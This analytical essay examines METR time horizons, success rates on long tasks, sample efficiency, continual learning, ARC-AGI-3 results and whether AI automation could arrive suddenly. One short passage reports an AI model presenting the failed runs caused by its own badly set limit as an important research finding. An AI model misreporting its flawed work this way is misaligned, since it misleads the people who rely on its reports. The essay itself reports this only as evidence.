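Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or contractor two hours, and someone who knew the project would need less time.

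The 50% horizon has grown enormously, as the figures in Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, show.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon's doubling time was a little under five months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised task set of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

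The recent figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

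METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement than on programming.

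### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that matches the arithmetic above. An agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, one with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

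Claude Opus 4.5 fell far short of this prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon should then have been a third of that, about an hour and a half, but it was only 27 minutes. GPT-5 had fallen short by less. Its 50% horizon on the same tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and tdo (2025) gives 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*.

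For an employer who needs 80% success, the tasks a model could handle grew only two minutes longer from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, although the headline figure more than doubled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the headline figure in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), writing that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance" and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

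METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But the estimated length of the 99% horizon depends heavily on the method. For Claude Opus 4.5, the constant-risk model implies about four minutes, while extending METR's curve through the two published figures gives about seven seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable, but they show that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

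#### Falling risk or uneven tasks

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk model. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant. If k is below 1, the risk seems to fall as a task goes on, as though an agent that got through the early difficulties would probably finish. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

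A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure within each group. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 97 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. The long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones, so its risk seems to fall over the course of a task even though it stays constant within each one.

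METR's own data suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like METR's is not enough to tell whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, and uses repeated attempts to find out. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a similar task twice as long. So the task length at which it succeeds twice in a row half the time should be half its ordinary horizon, the length at which it succeeds once half the time. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others.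 If the risk rises during a task, the length for two successes should be more than half the ordinary horizon. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models correspond to about 76% of the ordinary horizon in METR's original data and 70% in the newer data.

Zhao found no sign of falling risk, and some evidence of rising risk for the five strongest models in the original data. In the newer data, that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. Rising risk would fit the idea that errors compound, but the same numbers could arise if longer tasks get harder for AI faster than they do for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points.

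The uneven results weaken the claim that accumulated slips are the main problem. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks something the task requires, and working more carefully may not supply it. Retrying also helps less when the same tasks keep failing. If every failure were random and the employer could recognise good work, three attempts would raise a 50% success rate to 88%. With GPT-5's results, and assuming even odds on the third of tasks with mixed results, three attempts would raise it only to about 63%. But a firm that knew which tasks always succeeded could give those to the agent without supervision, so predicting failures would be valuable even if their number stayed the same.

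### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' actual assignments without help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents had on tasks half as long.

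The constant-risk model fails here too, since it predicts that an agent that completes 46% of tasks of one length will complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. The type of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says agents still often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

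At stricter standards, the horizons are short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours. Extrapolations of METR's trend to the newest models give horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate, though the extrapolation itself could account for some of that gap.

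METR's tasks are tidier than most work, which probably explains much of the difference. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: software can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake. An assistant who sends a confidential file to the wrong client can't undo the mistake the way a programmer can rerun a failed test.

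### One threshold or many

Reliability over long tasks fits poorly as a single missing ability that holds back automation, because it improves gradually. If jobs differ in how long the work runs before somebody checks it, AI should become able to do them one after another as the length of task it can complete reliably grows. Going from an hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eleven doublings, or more than three and a half years at one doubling every four months and over six years at one every seven months.

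The relevant length, however, may be the time between reviews rather than the length of the job. An accountant may stay for a decade, but her manager checks her work every week or so. If most office work runs for between 20 and 60 hours between reviews, a horizon that doubles every four months would cross the whole range in just over six months, making this a case of clustered thresholds. The horizon would have to be measured at the success rate the employer demands, which might be 95% at a travel agency and 99% at a hospital pharmacy.

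Some evidence suggests that METR's tasks cluster in difficulty, but only the short ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A small improvement in a model could therefore take its horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger improvement. If difficulty keeps climbing steadily for longer tasks, models should gradually become able to do programming work that takes hours or days. It is unknown whether the same is true of other office work.

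It also looks doubtful that reliability is the only missing ability. In its November assessment, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a bad test is a different problem from making mistakes during a long task, because an agent could carry out the bad design flawlessly for a week and still produce nothing of value.

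### Whether reliability depends on learning

Some forum writers think poor reliability results partly from a lack of continual learning. They argue that models' success rates collapse on tasks beyond a certain difficulty, while people's success rates level off or even rise with more time. Someone who gets a step wrong will practice that step until she almost never fails, so her error rate falls during the project.

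Hamilton's estimates give this idea some support. His curves imply that if a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the person succeeds about 20% of the time on tasks ten times that length, and the agent about 6%. On tasks a tenth of that length, the agent succeeds more often, 84% of the time compared with 74% for the person. But Zhao's objection also applies to people. Professionals vary in skill and background, which could flatten their curve even if nobody learned anything during a task.

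A different METR experiment also found that agents fall behind as work gets larger. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of human and AI efforts to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The best agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some agents made no real gains. The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which may have taught them where to look next. The agents' ideas may also have been worse, since the project's maintainer found many of them unoriginal.

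The 50% horizon rose from minutes to many hours while released models still had frozen weights, which is the strongest evidence that the two abilities are separate. An agent can keep a record of one day's work in its context window and use it to avoid repeating mistakes. Over several months, it would have to store far more experience and judge what still applied, which is much closer to the problem Patel described.

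METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If that history fits in a page of notes, reliability can keep growing without continual learning. But if the work depends on a feel for the system that nobody can write down, the length of task that models can complete reliably should stop growing at some point until they can learn on the job. Measurements so far show no such limit, but they become unreliable once tasks reach about two working days.

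### Computer use

Many office jobs also require an agent to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel to expect reliable agents of this kind by the end of 2026. Patel doubted this in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, partly because recorded examples are scarce and feedback takes a long time to arrive. Each long practice attempt also takes more computing power when the agent has to process images and video instead of text. He added that even ideas that look simple afterwards take years to work out, and pointed to the gap of about two years between GPT-4 and o1, the first model OpenAI trained to reason at length. He compared the computer use of mid-2025 to GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4.

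Part of the difficulty is that small error rates compound over many actions. If preparing a firm's taxes takes 500 actions on screen and the agent gets 99.9% of them right, it completes the job without an error only 61% of the time. Kokotajlo thought Patel's tax example might require a horizon of a month instead of a week, but he expected the trend to cover the difference in less than a year. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from a week to a month in about eight months.

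That estimate assumes that horizons in computer use are already as long as those in programming. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, although it has found similar growth rates in the other areas it examined. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth as long as programming's and grows at the same rate, it will reach any given length a little over two years later than programming's will.

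## Learning from few examples as the missing ability

Developers have few recordings of office work for training computer-using agents, but a new employee can learn the work without them. She watches a colleague use the accounting software, tries it herself and asks about whatever went wrong. People have better sample efficiency than AI systems, meaning they improve more per example or attempt. An AI system with human sample efficiency could learn the thousands of small workplace skills that nobody has recorded.

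### Learning quickly and remembering

A system can have sample efficiency without continual learning, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because people have both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model that learned fairly quickly and then forgot. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record of play grew, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older play, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model had been learning more than it could retain. Better storage of what it has learned may be enough for such a system.

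Suppose an image classifier never forgets a type of cell but needs 5,000 labelled pictures to learn a new one. If a laboratory comes across 20 useful examples a week, collecting enough pictures will take almost five years, and better memory would not shorten that time.

Some commercial systems resemble this classifier. In a press release, Partly (2026), which sells AI for car repair, says it trained its Interpreter model over six years on millions of cars. In the company's own test, Interpreter identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars, while the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified four in every 20. Training explains only part of the gap, because Interpreter also uses data licensed from manufacturers, while the general models had the open web. A single garage could never supply enough examples to teach a system the garage's own habits this way, although a worldwide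 trade can supply millions.

### Skills too small to train for

In December 2025, Patel centred his argument on small, local skills. He described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

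Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty. The laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for those slides, then another for the next small task. He argues that people are valuable at work because nobody has to build a pipeline for each task they do. Each day they do about a hundred things that require judgement or local knowledge, and these change from day to day.

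Patel also thought AI developers' spending suggested that they expected models to keep learning poorly from experience. They were paying a supply chain of companies for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that most of this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

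Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, attributed many of the gains in models' test scores to the billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers in the areas being tested. He compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which specialists helped program their reasoning directly into software. He took the need for so much expert work as a sign that models still lacked the core of human learning, and he moved his forecasts slightly later.

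Robotics may be the clearest example. People can learn with little practice to do useful work by controlling existing robots remotely, so the hardware is already good enough for many chores. Yet developers were collecting data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry and pick up dishes.

Developers can partly make up for a model's need for many examples by training a skill once and sharing it with every copy. If a spreadsheet training environment costs $50,000 and 100,000 firms use the resulting skill, each firm's share is 50 cents. Even a system that learned as fast as a person would waste effort if every copy had to learn Excel separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company, which would have to bear the whole training cost itself.

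The reply weakens his inference about spending, because shared training would make sense whether or not better learners were coming, and a developer that expected them in three years would still want revenue until then. The environments show what developers needed in 2025 but little about when that need will end.

Others told Patel that the environments were a step towards automated AI researchers, which would then solve the learning problem. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. He also noted that developers were training a consultant's PowerPoint skills, which an automated AI researcher doesn't need.

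Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, one engineer spends about a week on each environment, which fixes a single observed weakness in a model. At that rate, one engineer would need about two years to cover a hundred small skills, and many of those skills would have changed by then.

### The fixed cost of teaching a task

Economists can express Patel's argument as a comparison between a fixed cost and the savings that follow. Automating a task pays if

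v × T > F

where v is what the firm saves each year after running costs, T is the number of years before the task changes, and F is the cost of teaching the system.

Suppose identifying macrophages takes $5,000 of staff time a year, and the laboratory changes how it prepares slides every three years. Automation saves $15,000 between changes. If teaching the system costs $50,000, the laboratory loses $35,000 by automating. If it costs $500, the laboratory gains $14,500 and recovers its money in about five weeks.

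Better sample efficiency alone might not achieve this reduction. Suppose the $50,000 consists of $20,000 for 5,000 labelled cells and $30,000 for an engineer to build and test the system. If the system needed only 50 examples, labelling would cost $200, but the engineer's fee would still be twice the total saving. The cost falls to $500 only if the biologist can also teach the system herself, using perhaps $300 of her time.

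AI could also reduce both costs without learning from fewer examples itself. The early testers at Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra could help choose and train models and label the data for them. An agent that did this cheaply enough could build the macrophage classifier by the old, data-intensive method, though the laboratory would still need enough slides.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, measured how much such fixed costs matter in computer vision, the field that includes recognising cells. They used a training experiment to estimate the cost of adapting a vision model to a task, then built those costs into a model of the American economy. In that model, scale, meaning how much of a task there is to do, accounts for about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage over people across tasks. An earlier draft put the figure at roughly three-quarters, so it depends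 somewhat on the details of the model.

They project that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated vision tasks by 2035. These firms would have about five times as many employees on average as the rest. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* illustrates why larger firms are more likely to automate, using the example of a bank whose chatbot has few users. The bank can rent computing power and pay only for what it uses, but it has to pay the full cost of customising the chatbot however few people use it.

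These findings support Patel's claim that small tasks stay manual even when AI could do them. But they also describe automation spreading over a decade as computing gets cheaper, with no breakthrough in learning.

#### When many tasks would become profitable together

A gradual fall in the fixed cost can make many tasks worth automating at nearly the same time if automating each one saves a similar amount. For example, a firm might have 1,000 manual tasks, and automating each might save between $4,000 and $6,000 a year for three years. The most valuable become worth automating when the fixed cost falls to $18,000, and the least valuable when it falls to $12,000. If the cost halves every year, it falls from $18,000 to $12,000 in about seven months. If the savings instead ranged from $500 to $15,000 a year, about five years would pass between the first task becoming worth automating and the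 last.

If one AI release cut the cost from $50,000 to $500, all the tasks in both versions of the example would become profitable to automate on the same day, whether or not they were similar. Employment would change most in jobs where AI could already do the large, common tasks and only small, local ones remained.

But the release would have to reduce the cost for many kinds of task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one use. A better general model can reduce customisation costs for many uses, but by different amounts. In Farboodi and colleagues' economic model, data from one task can improve AI at related tasks, so automation can spread from one task to another. When these links are strong only within a core of data-rich industries, that core automates quickly and the rest of the economy automates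 later.

Some tasks may have no useful data at all. Reed argues that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. People have written plenty about how to close a funding round, for example, but have hardly recorded the steps themselves, whereas a program's code is the work itself. His objection is strongest against developers who hope to train every skill before release, because a system working inside a firm would produce its own examples. Reed expects AI companies to get the data they need by deploying models throughout the economy.

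### Greenblatt's case that the gap is one of degree

Greenblatt had told Patel that the gap between how well AI and people learn is only one of degree, and that it exists because AI is worse at checking its own work and learns less from each example. These weaknesses compound each other. If a manager comments on one report in 20, an employee who can judge her own work can learn from all 20, while one who depends on the manager learns only from the one. Better self-checking could therefore make up for learning less from each report. But Greenblatt added that a system's judgement has to stay reliable when the system trains against it. Otherwise the system may learn to produce reports that meet its own faulty standards but still annoy the manager.

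He expected developers to work around poor sample efficiency in several ways at once. They could build many practice environments, use more computing power where feedback is scarce, and share what one copy learned with all the others. On this view, AI might become very good at many jobs while still learning less from each example than a person does. People discussing his reply offered little public evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient. The case rested mostly on developers' strong incentives to improve it and on signs that more capable models learn faster.

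Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and said that AI training runs would soon reach 10²⁷. One such run would equal about 3,300 lifetimes. He inferred that if an AI system could learn as efficiently as the best humans, using about as much computing as a brain, existing computers would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI.

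He concluded that AI would either go on learning less from each example than the best humans do or need much more computing per example to match them. Well before AI fully matches people, its sample efficiency could still improve enough for it to learn a laboratory's slides.

The figure for the brain is a rough guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If a lifetime of thought took a thousand times as many operations, the training run would equal about three lifetimes, and the inference would be much weaker. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual learning began. And a system with enough computing power for 3,300 lifetimes of learning would still need something to learn from, which is where Reed's objection applies.

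### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

In 2026, AI improved abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how quickly a system adapts to something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of games in which the player sees a grid of coloured squares and makes one move at a time. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover both by experimenting. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The games avoid language and specialised knowledge.

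The score depends on how many moves the player needs, including those spent exploring. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of moves a capable human tester took and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The designers cap the reward for beating the human figure and give later levels more weight.

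When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's method of managing context, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. The gap between Astra's two scores again shows the difference between learning and remembering, because OpenAI's method preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Astra scored 96.7% with that method even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

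Astra also learned from less experience than people did. Under OpenAI's method, it used fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

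ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games.

#### From games to workplaces

The results are evidence against the view that language models are inherently poor at learning from few attempts. They also fit the economic argument well. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, which is less than the $500 in the macrophage example. Testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, so the AI still cost more than they did.

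Feedback is much poorer at work than in these games. The games' rules never change and a level clearly ends when the player wins, while a biologist may not find out for months that she has been counting the wrong cells. Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, so they cannot be used to test whether a system would still be improving after six months.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' code for turning numbers into colours although nobody had given it the code. For the new test, the designers kept some games private and made them unlike the public ones. That makes direct memorisation unlikely, but developers could still have trained their models on thousands of puzzle games they made themselves. If such training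 explains part of the rise, it is another example of the practice Patel described, of building in a skill ahead of time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a broader concern that tests in this series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Tests by Hong and colleagues suggest that this speed of learning does not yet carry over to real work. The leading models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas a staff designer made a clean one.

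Astra had trouble with self-checking, the other weakness Greenblatt identified. In a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

### Freelance work after September 2026

Astra's results on the Remote Labor Index don't show the large lead on paid work that it should have had if learning quickly in new situations had been the only thing holding AI back. The Center for AI Safety says the best score on that test has been doubling every three months, Welingelichte Kringen reports. Starting from 15.8% in July, that trend gives about 25% in early September and 40% in early November. Astra, released in September, scored 20.8%, slightly below the trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, close to it.

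The freelance market had not collapsed either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork published on 10 November, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in a reassuring result, but a sudden replacement of freelancers would have been hard to miss. In early December, Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged in *AI #197* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and continued to work mainly with Claude Opus 5.5.

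No jump in automation was visible by December 2026, but three months is a short time for firms to reorganise, and adoption figures take even longer to appear. The projects in the freelance test were also short and fully briefed, so fast learning could make little difference. A laboratory with its own way of preparing slides would be a better place to look for its effect, but none of these tests includes anything like that.

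## Whether the missing ability would arrive suddenly

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, so AI can improve abruptly on at least some measures. But to count as arriving suddenly, the missing ability would need more than a leap in test scores. It would have to go from too weak for most employers to good enough for them within a year or two. In the closest recent precedent, reasoning models made as much progress on tests within months as would ordinarily take a year or more, but their effect on paid work took longer to appear.

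### A simple missing piece

One argument for a jump, which AI Impacts calls "one algorithm", is that intelligence may rest on a few simple ideas, so researchers might discover it in a few steps that each bring a great deal of progress. Evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, and some people suspect that the mental moves needed to play Go are most of what other intellectual work requires. But deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may already be the simple idea. Much of the remaining work would then be adding computing power, which would usually bring steady progress.

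AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. It would want evidence that intelligence is simpler than other inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. This is a good reply to a claim about intelligence in general, but it is weaker against someone who can point to a specific gap in current systems.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes such a gap. Language models already have two kinds of memory that exceed a person's. Their weights hold so much knowledge that leading models score over 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with about 70% for experts with doctorates. Their context windows can hold a 300-page book word for word, and models can often learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples there. But nothing carries what they learn in the window into the weights. If developers supplied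 that connection, models would already have the vast knowledge and quick learning to go with it. According to the essay, a step change in general ability is therefore possible if new continual learning methods work at scale and no other major obstacle appears.

Context distillation already offers a crude way to train what an agent learns in context into its weights, but it would transfer the agent's mistaken beliefs along with its useful lessons. The overhang argument therefore probably understates what is missing.

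A reader's comment beneath the essay says the main obstacle is training data. Developers train models to handle long contexts on books, PDFs and snippets joined together, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A design such as Google's Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on suitable examples. Collecting those examples would be slow and expensive. But if a company collected them privately, the ability might appear quickly in a design it already had, and outsiders would see the new ability without having seen the work that led to it.

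### Arrival in stages

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Developers have been improving the ability since then, and he thinks models still have a long way to go in how much text they can use and how well they understand it. In December 2025, he predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work.

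He also doubts that the first company to make continual learning work would dominate the market. People who used the feature would soon work out how it was built, and rivals would copy it and improve it slightly. Learning from customers would also bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot that was useful to the others, but the millionth would rarely encounter anything new. If errors fell by a fifth each time the number of copies at work grew tenfold, going from 1,000 copies to a million would cut errors only by about half.

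Rival AI companies catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. This supports Patel's doubts about one company dominating, but it is weak evidence against a sudden jump in automation across the economy. If several companies offer the ability within months, employers can get it sooner and probably more cheaply.

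Kokotajlo also imagines stages, but much shorter ones. In *AI 2027*, the makeshift method of weekly and then daily retraining appears early in 2027, and better methods replace it around the middle of the year. Suppose each weekly round closed 5% of the remaining gap between an AI system and an experienced employee. No single round would look like a breakthrough, yet 26 rounds would close about 74% of the gap in six months. An employer who reviews its staffing once a year would experience this as a sudden change. The calculation assumes that the system retains what it learned in earlier rounds, which catastrophic forgetting could prevent.

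Patel and Kokotajlo agree that the missing ability will improve gradually, but Patel expects this to take many years and Kokotajlo expects it to take months. Even on Patel's slower timeline, automation could still come in a burst if most jobs needed nearly the same level of learning ability.

#### New methods often start out worse

People who expect gradual progress often argue that a new method usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. Early guns were slower to fire and much less accurate than crossbows. While a new method is catching up, competitors notice it and invest in it, so it should not be a surprise when it overtakes the old one.

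A new method can be a large advance and still be a poor substitute for the old one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was far quicker than the week or more a ship needed, but a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable also stopped working after about a month. Google's Hope design similarly reduces forgetting but is much worse than a standard model at exact recall.

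If the missing ability is weak at first, only people following its development will have warning. Early cars were crude and hardly reduced the use of horses until the cars improved. A stable owner might have noticed nothing until customers left, even though an engineer could have followed the progress of cars for years. AI companies also keep much of their research private, so a method could improve past its weak early stage before anyone outside knew about it.

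### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies have jumped far ahead of their past trend. The researchers looked for likely cases, gathered historical data on each, and compared every new data point with the progress expected by then. They counted jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, called those of more than 100 years "large", and called those that clearly broke from the earlier trend "robust".

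A study of 38 trends in 21 areas found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 39 of them were large. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they all came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and a pyramid built around 2650 BC. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and about 1.4% of new data points produced one.

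The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Two of the trends came from AI. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the error rates in an image recognition contest jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress, although the contest included AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular.

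These results make a jump of a century's progress in AI look unlikely, but the premise of *sudden arrival* can be true without one, because AI improves a lot in a single year. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a jump of one year's progress makes it eight times as long. AI Impacts would not count such a jump, but it could take an agent from an afternoon's work to most of a week's work.

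#### A threshold that released years of progress

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic comes close to the idea of a gating capability. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which Grace notes was only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But the earliest planes could fly only a few hundred feet. Both speed and range improved over the following years, but the gains in speed didn't make ocean crossings faster until planes had enough range to make the trip. That happened in 1919, when a modified bomber crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. On one of its measures, AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

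Range was the missing ability, and the speed gained while range was still too short was an overhang. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone following the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump. Similarly, someone who tracked AI's learning ability separately from its other skills might see a jump coming.

The flight record jumped partly because it covered only ocean crossings, which excluded the useful flights planes were making over land well before 1919. A count of jobs that AI can do from start to finish has the same defect, because it excludes the work AI does alongside people. On-the-job learning could therefore cause a jump in that count and a much smaller one in the value of AI's work.

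### Uneven skills and foreseeable payoffs

The flight is also relevant to the argument about self-driving cars and bicycles, which AI Impacts calls "uneven skills". The group replied that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. It also noted that uneven skills should arise whenever one kind of process replaces another. Since large jumps are rare, uneven skills must seldom cause them.

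Its later study slightly weakens the argument that a sudden jump is unlikely because such jumps are rare, since planes replacing ships did cause a large one. But AI with missing abilities is easier to make use of than a plane with too little range. A plane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use to passengers who needed to cross it, while a programmer can use a model that writes good code even if it learns nothing from one day to the next. Uneven skills should therefore cause the biggest jumps in work where AI helps people little until it can do the whole job.

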